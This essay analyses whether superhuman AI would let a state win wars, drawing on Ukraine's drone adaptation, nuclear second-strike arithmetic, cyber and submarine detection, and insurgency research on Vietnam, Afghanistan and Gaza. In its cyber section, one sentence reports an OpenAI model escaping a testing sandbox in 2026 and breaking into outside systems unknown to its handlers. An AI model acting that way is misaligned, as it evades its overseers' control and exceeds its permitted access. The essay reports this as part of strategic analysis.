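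Scharre observed in 2024 that the AI on the battlefield was several years behind the state of the art. Ruzic says that Western weapons programmes usually take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while Russian engineers can modify a weapon in weeks. If a programme produces one new weapon every five years and the enemy counters it in six weeks, its latest weapon is uncountered about 2% of the time. A state six months behind its rival in AI research could be ahead on the battlefield if its army adopted new systems a year sooner than its rival's.

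### Keeping up with a superhuman adapter

Neither side in Ukraine adapts far faster than the other, so the war cannot show what a large gap would do. The closest evidence comes from within the Ukrainian army. According to Patt, units with their own programmers got about 50% efficiency from their drones, while those that waited for companies to update the software struggled to reach 20%. Both kinds of unit faced the same enemy, but the ones with programmers may have been better in other ways.

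A slower side has one advantage, because countering an innovation is often easier than inventing it. Russia spent years developing sophisticated jammers, and drones controlled by cable defeated them. Thermal cameras already existed when the Ukrainians needed them. The weaker side's AI may only have to recognise which existing tool solves a new problem. A superhuman AI on the stronger side could respond by discarding every idea with an obvious counter, or by preparing its response to that counter in advance.

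The weaker side also needs to work on many problems at once. Suppose that each of its engineering teams takes three weeks to counter one innovation. If a new one arrives every two weeks, a single team's backlog grows by nearly nine problems a year, while two teams can keep up. If one arrives every day, the weaker side needs 21 teams, and even then 21 innovations will be working against it at any moment. Since running more copies of an AI adds more teams, a state with mediocre AI and plenty of computers might keep its backlog from growing, but each innovation would still take three weeks to counter.

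A team can't start on a countermeasure until somebody notices that there is something to counter. Drones leave wreckage, and Russian specialists examined captured Bumblebee drones and reported on their quality. But a cyber weapon that deletes itself, or a better way of choosing targets, may leave nothing to examine.

Physical work also slows the superhuman side, but it does not limit how often innovations arrive, because an AI can run many projects in parallel. Even if each project takes 9 weeks to build, test and deliver, thirty projects started at regular intervals would deliver an innovation about every two days. Factories and test ranges would have to handle all thirty projects at once, which is easier for software than for missiles.

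The greatest danger to the slower side is that it may have no time to adapt. Ukraine adapted over several years of war. If the leading side expected its new weapons to lose their effect quickly, it could hold them back and use them together. An AI that produced one innovation every two weeks would have 26 after a year, and if the leading side used them all on the first day, the enemy would face 26 unfamiliar problems at once. If the enemy needed three months to solve them and the war ended in three weeks, its solutions would come too late. Some of the 26 would fail because nobody had tried them against a real opponent, but even half would be far more than any army in Ukraine has faced at once.

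### Defences against attacks nobody has invented yet

The weaker side can reduce the number of problems it has to solve by preparing defences that don't depend on knowing how the attack will work. Biddle thinks the most important adaptations in Ukraine are changes in behaviour, above all dispersion, cover and concealment. These measures worked against the artillery of 1918 and still help against drones, because any weapon has to find and reach its target. If such measures stopped 80% of the superhuman side's daily innovations, the average number still working would fall from 21 to about four, and five teams could keep up.

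Dispersion protects soldiers by making them more expensive to attack. Ten accurate strikes can hit 300 soldiers standing in ten groups, but if they spread out in threes, the attacker has to find and strike 100 groups. That protection weakens as precise weapons become cheaper. An artillery commander is unlikely to use a guided shell on three men, but a drone pilot with plenty of drones may well attack them.

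Hardening means protecting a target with earth, concrete or armour. A thick roof stops fragments no matter who or what aimed the shell. But fibre-optic drones can already get round some roofs by flying along trenches and into buildings.

Disconnecting a machine removes the links through which an enemy can jam, deceive or take it over. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Ukrainian software that keeps working when communications are poor or parts of the system fail. In February 2026, Ukraine restricted Russia's use of the Starlink satellite network to control long-range drones, which showed the risk of relying on a link. A disconnected machine can still be tampered with before it reaches the army. In the first year of the war nearly all Ukrainian drones depended on Chinese components, according to CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, and by 2025 about 38% still did.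 Disconnected machines also can't warn each other or combine their fire.

Nobody can test these defences against attacks that don't exist yet. Their record so far may make them look stronger than they are, because they have faced weapons that people designed mainly for other purposes. A superhuman AI facing a dispersed, dug-in and offline enemy would look for attacks that get past all three defences. The 80% in the example might hold for inventions in general but be much lower for the ones the AI chose to build.

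An army that scatters, digs in and switches off its radios finds it hard to attack, which matters less to a state that only wants to avoid conquest. Such a state can protect its troops this way, but it can't scatter a port or bury a city, and its hospitals and factories depend on a connected electricity grid.

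## Whether new weapons would remove the limits

Fog, friction, production and adaptation all limit what a state can do with weapons much like today's. Those who expect superhuman AI to decide wars mostly expect it to invent different ones. Their argument is strongest when it rests on four premises:

1. Superhuman AI makes research much faster.
2. That research produces weapons that today's forces have no defence against.
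3. The leader can field these weapons before its rivals can respond.
4. Once in the field, the weapons give the leader a decisive advantage.

If all four are true, a state that has enough to deny victory today could suddenly lose that protection. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument a 24% chance. (The leader might still win in some other way, such as by outproducing everyone.)

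The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A state could fall well short of that standard and still impose its aims on a neighbour. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what meets the standard depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also take far more than the ability to destroy, because the ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

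Mitre's 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists the sudden emergence of what RAND researchers call a "wonder weapon" as the first of the five problems. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to strike back by cyberattack. The victim could still retaliate with missiles, so even this weapon would not be decisive against every opponent.

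### From the laboratory to the field

The first premise is plausible, but it requires extremely fast research. Fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade, as Aschenbrenner describes, would mean working at least ten times as fast as now. By Amdahl's formula, even instant thinking would achieve that only if thinking now takes up at least 90% of development time. That may be true of software, but the share is surely much lower for an interceptor or a submarine, because engineers have to build prototypes, test them and wait for the results. AI could shorten the physical work by simulating some tests and running others in parallel, but somebody would still have to check the simulations against real hardware.

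The second premise is hard to test because it allows any weapon that anyone can imagine. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares such debates to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do, such as send anything faster than light or predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. He admits that these limits leave room for a great many weapons.

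Armies have faced entirely unfamiliar weapons before. A commenter in KatjaGrace's discussion cites the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men each time defeated an empire of millions. Others reply that the Spaniards also had many local allies and carried diseases to which their enemies had no immunity. Steel and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage, but it is hard to say how far they would have got without the allies and the diseases.

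Fearon doubts the third premise most. Even if an AI designs an excellent drone swarm, people still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train units to use it. Mitre similarly argues that, historically, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. Suppose a leader needs 24 months to build and install a new weapon, and a rival notices after 12 months and needs 18 more to protect itself. The rival is protected after 30 months, so the leader has six months to use its advantage. If the leader needs 36 months instead, the rival is protected six months before the weapon is ready.

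Surprise therefore matters as much as speed. In the same 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it caught most of the world unprepared. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, he noted, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. This comparison is less reassuring about states, because a great power starts much closer to that size.

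The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 shows that a state can have a revolutionary weapon years before its rivals and still not dominate the world. People still argue about why. One commenter thinks the United States could have dominated the world if it had used its few bombs on Soviet cities and quickly built more. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Bostrom's explanation is partly that people are cautious. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he thinks many of the things that keep people from exploiting such a lead, including their reluctance to risk everything on a 50–50 chance, would not restrain an artificial system. But an AI that obeyed a government would presumably take only the risks the government accepted.

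### What a second-strike force protects

The clearest existing case of "enough to deny" is a second-strike force, which is a set of nuclear weapons that a country could still use to retaliate after being attacked. Fearon explains that nuclear weapons can reach an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A larger army or economy therefore doesn't help the stronger side unless that side can find, disable or intercept the weapons.

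His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but that doesn't make an invasion any safer as long as some North Korean missiles would survive to hit back. The example is imperfect, because nobody invaded North Korea in the decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It already had an alliance with China and artillery within range of Seoul.

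This protection has limits. Fearon thinks nuclear states could still clash over interests they consider vital, in places such as Kashmir or Taiwan. He compares such crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as the strength of its army. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and he thinks the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize some territory from them, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones.

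How good would an attacker have to be to remove this protection? If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, independently of the others, it destroys all of them only 37% of the time, so at least one survives 63% of the time. In general,

chance that at least one warhead survives = 1 − pⁿ

where p is the chance of destroying each warhead and n is the number of warheads.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | 20 warheads | 100 warheads | 500 warheads |
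|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

An attacker facing 100 warheads would need to destroy each with 99.99% reliability to reduce the chance that any survive to 1%. Several weapons could contribute to that reliability. If a first strike destroyed 90% of the warheads and a missile defence stopped 90% of the rest, each warhead would have a 1% chance of getting through, the same as if the first strike alone were 99% effective.

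The formula assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others, which is rarely true. A hundred warheads on five submarines have only five hiding places. If the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, at least one submarine survives only 5% of the time. Warheads can also share a radio link, a brand of computer chip or a maintenance contractor. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding a flaw that disables all 100 warheads at once, and otherwise has a 90% chance of destroying each one. Each warhead still has a 99% chance of being lost, but at least one warhead survives only about 10% of the time, and in those cases about ten survive on average.

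Owning several kinds of weapon reduces the danger that a single flaw disables the whole force. If the force consists of submarines, mobile missiles and bombers, and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding a flaw that disables all the weapons of each kind, it disables all three kinds 73% of the time. The chance that something survives rises from 10% with one kind to 27% with three, which is still alarmingly low for the defender.

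### A disabling cyberattack

A decisive cyberattack would have to disable a rival's means of retaliation everywhere at once and keep them disabled until the attacker had destroyed the weapons or replaced the government. Fearon points out that cutting a nuclear force's communications disarms it only for a while. Software can also damage machines physically, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iranian centrifuges. That damage could last longer, but the owner could eventually repair or replace the machines.

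The main physical obstacle is isolation. Weisiger writes that no AGI could reliably get past an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. He also observes that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not disabled Ukrainian society. An air gap can still be crossed, as Stuxnet showed when it reached machines that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. Software barriers are weaker still. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* recounts how an OpenAI model escaped in 2026 from a sandbox, a supposedly secure testing environment, and broke into outside systems without its handlers' knowledge. No nuclear force can isolate itself completely, because submarines and mobile launchers have to receive orders by radio. Fearon thinks strong encryption combined with random codes on paper could protect those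 orders.

AI is getting better at hacking. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND compared AI agents with people on offensive cyber tasks in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). They found that the AI of April 2026 made these skills far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI help showed no statistically significant improvement and almost never solved the harder challenges.

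It is less clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The National Academies in Washington expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because it can easily speed up tasks such as finding flaws and tricking people into revealing passwords. The research institute CNAS (2025) argues that attackers may also have lower costs. If checking one system thoroughly with the best AI costs $10,000, a defender with 10,000 systems has to spend $100 million to check them all, while an attacker can check just ten of them for $100,000.

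Arguments that AI will help cyber defenders mostly concern the longer run. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that defenders could gain more than attackers by automating work that now overwhelms them and by using their power to delay and obstruct intruders, but warns that this outcome is far from guaranteed. Burdette's RAND team recommends that the US military use AI to make its networks more resilient. Galvin's National Academies news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), reports that AI can strengthen security in the long run if governments and companies invest and coordinate.

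However, most of this evidence concerns ordinary break-ins, for which an attacker needs only one weak point. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state has to get into every system that could launch a weapon, because the defender needs only one that still works. As with the 20 columns that all had to arrive on time, a 95% chance of breaking into each of 20 unrelated systems gives only a 36% chance of breaking into all of them. So AI could make theft and sabotage much easier without coming close to disarming a nuclear state. The exception, again, is a flaw that all 20 systems share, and a superhuman AI would presumably look for one.

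Fearon thinks cyber weapons could matter more in conventional war. If one side could remove every intruder from its own networks and disable the enemy's command system at the same time, its army would have a large advantage, at least briefly. If both sides had broken into each other's networks, neither could trust its own equipment, and both might hesitate to start complicated operations.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

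The second candidate is a network of sensors that locates all of a rival's hidden weapons. It would have to find them at about the same time and track them until the attacker's weapons arrived.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance. Sound is the best way to search over long ranges, but modern submarines are very quiet. A single detection also goes out of date quickly. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres after one hour and 180,000 square kilometres after a day. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher travelling on land at 50 kilometres an hour could be 25 kilometres away. The attacker therefore has to follow the launcher and steer the missile in flight, or fire from much closer.

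The best recent assessments are sceptical, though they rest on arguments rather than measurements. Weisiger writes that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them. Fearon stresses how much an attacker would have to get right at once, against submarines, launchers, bombers in the air and underground caches. He also argues that combining so much sensor data may be too hard to compute, but this argument is as weak here as it was for tracking vehicles. His stronger reason is that the defender can respond by deploying decoys, hiding weapons in new places or, as a colleague suggested to him, moving its missile submarines into lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't reach them.

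The defender can respond in time only if it knows about the problem. During the Cold War, American microphones on the seabed tracked many Soviet submarines for years. The Soviet navy learned how vulnerable its submarines were partly from a spy, and then built quieter ones. If an AI detected submarines from a faint pattern in data that a navy already collected, their owner might not notice, because no new equipment would appear. That makes this the most worrying of the three candidates. The attacker would still need enough weapons in the right places to act on what it knew, and preparations on that scale are harder to hide.

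### Near-complete missile defence

To remove the threat of retaliation, a missile defence would have to stop almost every warhead. The table applies here too, if p is the chance of intercepting each warhead. If that chance is 99% and 100 warheads are fired, at least one gets through 63% of the time.

Fearon considers the physical obstacles to missile defense even greater than those to a first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of an orbit before coming down can change course unpredictably in flight. Decoys are cheap, and above the atmosphere a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. An orbiting interceptor is over any given launch site only briefly, so the defender needs many in orbit to have one in range at the right moment. Rapid industrial growth might supply them, but a rival would see them being launched and have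 years to prepare.

A state could also stop relying on missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a state might smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia. He seems to doubt that AGI could detect all such smuggling.

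That is more a dismissal than an argument. He also lets the defender answer each new threat with another countermeasure, but rarely asks how long the countermeasure would take. A navy needs years to build a submarine. If an AI-equipped leader could produce a new threat every few months, the defender might know how to counter each one but not build the countermeasure in time. However, the leader would have to defeat every means of delivery at the same time, and the defender could keep old ones in service.

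### Weapons that nobody can rehearse

Even a weapon that would work is of limited use if its owner can't be sure it will. No government can fully rehearse a disarming strike, and Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds of success for a single event with thousands of uncertain steps. Simulations would help, but they depend on assumptions that only a real attack would test.

An attacker would need many tests to be confident in a new weapon. To be 95% confident that it works at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. An attacker who must destroy 100 warheads, and will accept only a 1% risk that any survive, needs a weapon that works 99.99% of the time. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 30,000 successes in a row. The tests would also have to resemble the real attack, in which the enemy would be trying to make the weapon fail.

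Some parts are easier to test than others. A state that believed it could track its rival's submarines could check this by following them for years in peacetime and comparing its results with sightings of them leaving and returning to port. It could test its missile defence against its own missiles, but not against its rival's decoys. A disabling cyberattack is the hardest to test, because trying it on the rival might reveal the flaw it depends on, and a routine software update might remove that flaw at any time.

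Uncertainty protects a nuclear state only if its rival is cautious. A leader whose AI had made thousands of correct predictions might trust its forecast of a successful first strike, even though none of those predictions concerned anything similar. Fearon still thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely, because few political aims would be worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

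### Attacking before the weapon is ready

A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while it still has it. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". RAND's Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe. Belief in a wonder weapon might therefore start a war even if the weapon could never work. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought that AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive American response.

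The choice depends on how much harm acting would do, as well as on how much a government fears the weapon. Suppose a government considers a war now half as bad as being at a rival's mercy later. If it were sure that the war would stop the rival's project, it would have reason to attack once it thought the weapon was more than 50% likely to work. If quiet sabotage would stop the project just as surely and do a tenth as much harm as the war, a 5% chance would be enough. Sabotage is therefore likely to tempt governments long before war does. It is also harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

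In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on surviving the transition to AGI instead of trying to win the race. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries produce. If this worked, being second would be less dangerous and there would be less reason to attack first.

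Some ways of preserving a deterrent would add to the danger, however. Bombs hidden in a rival's cities could go off by accident or fall into the hands of terrorists. Fearon also suggests that a state afraid of hackers could program its missiles before launch and give them no radio link afterwards. He admits this would be dangerous, and the state could not recall missiles launched by mistake.

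## Battlefield superiority and political victory

Suppose the new weapons of the state leading in AI work as promised, and its rival has no nuclear missiles. The leading state wins the fighting, but it still has to get what it went to war for. It can take and hold an island by killing or driving off the garrison. But if it also wants the islanders to pay taxes, obey a new government and stop shooting at patrols, it needs their cooperation, which destroying their army may not produce.

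### Aims that need the other side's consent

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan built a theory of war on this difference. In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), she asks why states with enormous advantages often fail to achieve even limited aims against much weaker opponents. She argues that some aims depend mostly on military strength, and others mostly on how much each side is willing to suffer. In her theory, the more an aim depends on willingness to suffer, the more likely a strong state is to underestimate the losses needed to win.

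The University of Georgia's *Power play* gives examples from Iraq. Force alone was enough to drive Iraqi troops out of Kuwait in 1991 and to overthrow Saddam Hussein in 2003, but ending the sectarian violence that followed and building support for the new government needed Iraqis to cooperate.

According to her later figures in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, military interventions by major powers lasted 15 months on average and 75% of them succeeded when force alone could achieve the aim. When the aim required the target's compliance, they lasted 36 months on average and fewer than half succeeded. The World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* describes a study by Sullivan and Michael Koch of 126 wars great powers have fought since the Second World War. Overthrowing a government or defending an ally nearly always worked, but fewer than a third of attempts to impose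 a political outcome did.

These results depend on how researchers classify aims and when they decide that a war is over. The invasion of Iraq was a success in May 2003 but part of a failure by 2006. The figures probably also understate how useful superior force is. A weak government that expects to lose will often give in to a threat without a war, so the wars that do happen are mostly against opponents who have decided to resist.

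### Unequal stakes

Willingness to suffer is also central to the oldest modern explanation. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, points out that France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000, but could not hold it with nearly 200,000 after the Vietnamese began a guerrilla war in 1946. He was writing about irregular wars, in which at least one side avoids open battle and fights as guerrillas or insurgents. The insurgents are fighting a total war, but they cannot invade the stronger country, so its survival is never in question and the war is only one of its many concerns.

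The stronger country therefore stops fighting long before it runs out of soldiers. In 1968, at the peak of the ground war, American troops in Vietnam amounted to less than 0.25% of the US population. France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3% of its forces in Indochina, but it destroyed the government's ability to continue the war. In Algeria, the French army broke up the independence movement's network in the capital, partly by torture. France still gave up the country within four years. Mack thinks this was mainly because the French had tired of the burden of the war.

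As an illustration, suppose that in such a war the stronger state will give up after 5,000 deaths and the weaker side after 500,000. To win, the stronger state has to kill more than 100 enemies for each soldier it loses. If it kills 20, it will win nearly every battle and still reach its limit first. If it kills 200, it will win the war after losing 2,500 soldiers. In theory, then, better weapons can overcome unequal stakes. But guerrillas can avoid battle for years, and voters may lose patience with a long war even if few soldiers are dying.

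Mack built his argument on a handful of wars, most of which the stronger side lost, so he can't show how often strong states win despite having little at stake. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, adds that strong states often persuade themselves that they have a lot at stake. Britain fought two small Boer republics in South Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it believed India's safety depended on controlling the Cape. He also notes that weaker sides have won more and more often since 1800, which unequal stakes alone can't explain, because the stakes were just as unequal in the nineteenth century.

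### Refusing to fight the stronger side's war

Arreguín-Toft himself argues that the outcome depends on the two sides' strategies. A direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. A weak side's indirect approach is guerrilla war, and a strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians. He expects the strong side to win if both use the same approach, because nothing then offsets its advantage. If the approaches differ, he expects the war to drag on until the strong side's public or elite forces it to stop.

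He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, after halving the stronger side's strength to allow for its other commitments. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and these lasted 2.7 years on average. When the approaches differed, the weak side won 63% of the wars, which lasted an average of 4.9 years.

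A set of reading notes from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the results in his later book, which continues to 2003. Converted from percentages into wars, they look like this:

| | Strong side won | Weak side won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 116 | 35 | 151 |
| Opposite approaches | 8 | 14 | 22 |

The weak side did much better when the approaches differed, but they differed in only 22 wars. Of the weak side's 49 victories, 35 came in wars where both sides used the same approach, so the theory does not explain most of the upsets. One of Arreguín-Toft's coding rules also favours his result. He counted a bombing campaign as barbarism if it kept killing civilians after damage reports had cast doubt on whether it was working, so the campaigns he counted were likely to be failing already.

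His measure of power leaves out technology, which is the main gap for the question of AI. It multiplies a country's population by the size of its armed forces, so a small state with far better weapons could appear in the data as the weak side.

### Armies that don't know whom they are fighting

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, conclude that some technology made armies worse at fighting insurgents. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century, but became increasingly less likely to in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson mainly blame the mechanisation of armies after the First World War. Soldiers who marched and bought food locally had to deal with the people around them, so they learned much more about who was an insurgent than soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles and are supplied from distant bases.

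A hypothetical example shows how wrongful arrests can strengthen an insurgency. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 adults in a town are insurgents. An army arrests 90 of them, along with 990 other people, or 10% of the rest. If one wrongful arrest in ten drives a relative to join the insurgents, they gain 99 recruits and grow from 100 to 109. If the army knew the town well enough to arrest the same 90 insurgents but only 1% of everyone else, they would gain about 10 recruits and shrink to about 20.

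Lyall and Wilson used data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, and compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, one much more mechanised than the other. More mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and states whose opponents had outside support. But armies mechanised in the same decades that nationalism spread, colonial empires collapsed and rival powers began arming each other's rebels. Statistical controls can only partly separate these causes. The two divisions also worked in different provinces, so mechanisation was not the only difference between them.

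### Vietnam

By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States and its allies were 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam. From 1965, American troops destroyed most of the regular units that stood and fought them. North Vietnam's leaders studied these battles and concluded that their units would lose almost any such battle. They told their troops to get so close to the Americans that the Americans could not safely call in aircraft or artillery, and they put more effort into guerrilla war in the South.

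American superiority did much less against the guerrillas. The army relied on artillery and air strikes that killed many villagers, and the balance slowly moved towards the insurgents. From 1965 to 1968 the US bombed the North, aiming to hurt its government enough that it would stop supporting the insurgents. According to Arreguín-Toft, the North's leaders feared and hated the bombing but never considered changing their aims. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that reaching their breaking point would have meant something close to genocide.

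The two sides did have very different limits. About 58,000 Americans died, while the Vietnamese government said in 1995 that the communist side had lost 1.1 million fighters, or about 19 for each American. The ratio is much lower if South Vietnamese soldiers are included. The communists' Tet offensive of 1968 was a costly military failure. But President Lyndon Johnson then decided not to run again, and Washington refused the generals' request for more troops for the first time.

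The guerrillas did not win the war by themselves, however. North Vietnam's regular army captured Saigon with tanks in 1975, two years after American forces had left. American air power had helped stop a similar invasion in 1972. Superior force could prevent a communist victory for as long as the United States was willing to use it. But it could not make the North give up, and the United States lost the will to continue before the North did.

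### Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan began with a quicker success in 2001, when American aircraft, a few hundred special forces and CIA officers, and Afghan militias drove the Taliban out of Kabul and Kandahar within about two months. The Belfer Center's description of Arreguín-Toft's book, published before the war ended, lists the war as an American victory won "in a few months".

The Taliban recovered in Pakistan, where American ground troops could not follow, and returned as insurgents. An article in *Small Wars Journal* argues that American leaders were slow to recognise the insurgencies in Afghanistan and Iraq, partly because high technology had worked so well in the 1991 Gulf War. The American force peaked at about 100,000 in 2010–11. It could take almost any village, and the Taliban could not hold a major city while American aircraft were overhead.

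But the United States wanted an Afghan government that could survive without it. Many Afghans considered that government corrupt, and its army depended on American air support and contractors. The United States agreed in 2020 to leave, and Kabul fell in August 2021, before the withdrawal was complete. Afghan forces had about 300,000 members on paper, several times most estimates of the Taliban's strength.

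American casualties don't explain the outcome of the war in Afghanistan very well. From 2015 to 2020, fewer than 25 American service members died there each year. Low losses probably helped the United States stay longer, but the extra years did not make Afghans more willing to fight for the government. This is evidence against the idea that robots could win such wars simply by sparing the occupier's soldiers.

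### Gaza

The war in Gaza is more relevant to AI because the Israeli army used software to help choose its targets. It began after Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took 251 hostages. One Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. A former Israeli chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system had produced 100 in a day.

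How the Israeli army used a second system, Lavender, is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that about 10% of its choices were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking information and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

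The number of people killed, and how many of them were fighters, is also disputed. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, had counted more than 67,000 dead by the ceasefire of October 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. Israel said in early 2025 that it had killed about 20,000 fighters, but a leaked Israeli military database listed only about 8,900 as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. The army disputed the figures that journalists drew from the database.

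Israel killed Hamas's most senior leaders and destroyed much of Gaza. But in January 2025 Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost. Israeli troops rescued eight hostages alive, while most of the others who survived came home through deals with Hamas. When the 2025 ceasefire began, Hamas still controlled part of the territory and had not disarmed. This fits Sullivan's distinction, since Israel could kill commanders without anyone's consent but needed Hamas to hand over the hostages.

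Nobody outside the Israeli army can tell how differently the war would have gone without the software. But both this war and the American war on Iran in 2026 show that an army can find targets far faster and still be unable to dictate terms.

### Can AI change people's minds?

An occupier with superhuman AI might try to persuade people instead of bombing them. Weisiger doubts that this would work. AI propaganda could make people distrust even true messages, he writes, but no wording would make officials, soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. He expects the propaganda to backfire by strengthening nationalist resistance if people come to believe that a machine wrote any message that suits the enemy.

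AI is already very persuasive in other settings. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that AI changed what people did as well as what they said they thought. But donating is a small sacrifice, and the study did not test whether AI could get people to accept foreign rule, or how they would respond if they knew that an army at war with them was running the system.

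Weisiger may be right about core interests and still overestimate how much protection they give. A message can change what someone does by changing his beliefs about the situation, even if his interests stay the same. Suppose a soldier will fight as long as he thinks his side has at least a 30% chance of winning. If a message lowers his estimate from 40% to 25%, he surrenders. Something like this happened in Afghanistan in 2021, when the Taliban used phone calls and local elders to convince isolated garrisons that the war was lost. Many surrendered without a fight, which made later messages more believable.

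An AI could have that conversation with every soldier in an army at once, in his own dialect and with knowledge of his family and debts. The defending government could confiscate phones or have its own AI respond, but neither would help much if the message was true.

### Occupation with superhuman AI

The studies of irregular war describe occupiers who knew little about the population, lost soldiers that their voters cared about, and misjudged what their opponents would accept. Superhuman AI could change all three.

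Surveillance would address the problem that Lyall and Wilson describe. An occupier could use cameras, phone records and drones to learn who meets whom, perhaps well enough to reduce wrongful arrests in the invented town from 990 to 99. China has used a cruder system in Xinjiang. According to leaked government documents, a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps. Because China already controlled Xinjiang and had many police there, this is stronger evidence that surveillance can help to keep control than that it can establish control over a hostile country. It also shows that an occupier may not want to spare innocent people, even if it knows who they are.

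Robots would address the problem of casualties. In the example of unequal stakes, a state that sends only machines never reaches its limit of 5,000 deaths, however long the war lasts. Robots could also provide a larger force than any recent occupier has been able to afford. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents, or 800,000 for a country of 40 million. If each robot cost $20,000 a year to own and run, that force would cost $16 billion a year, about a sixth of what the United States spent a year on the war in Afghanistan at its height.

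Insurgents would still have reasons to resist, and could attack the robots, their power supplies or the occupier's own cities. But they could no longer count on soldiers' deaths to turn the occupier's public against the war. Mack's mechanism would then depend only on the money and attention the war takes up, and a rich state can tolerate a cheap war for a long time.

Better bargaining might reduce the need to fight. An AI that understood what each rebel commander wanted could offer one an amnesty, another a governorship and a third a pension. In Iraq, violence fell sharply in 2007 and 2008 after many Sunni fighters changed sides, some of them for American pay, although the United States also sent more troops and scholars disagree about which mattered more. An AI might also judge an enemy's resolve more accurately than people do, and advise its government against wars it would not win.

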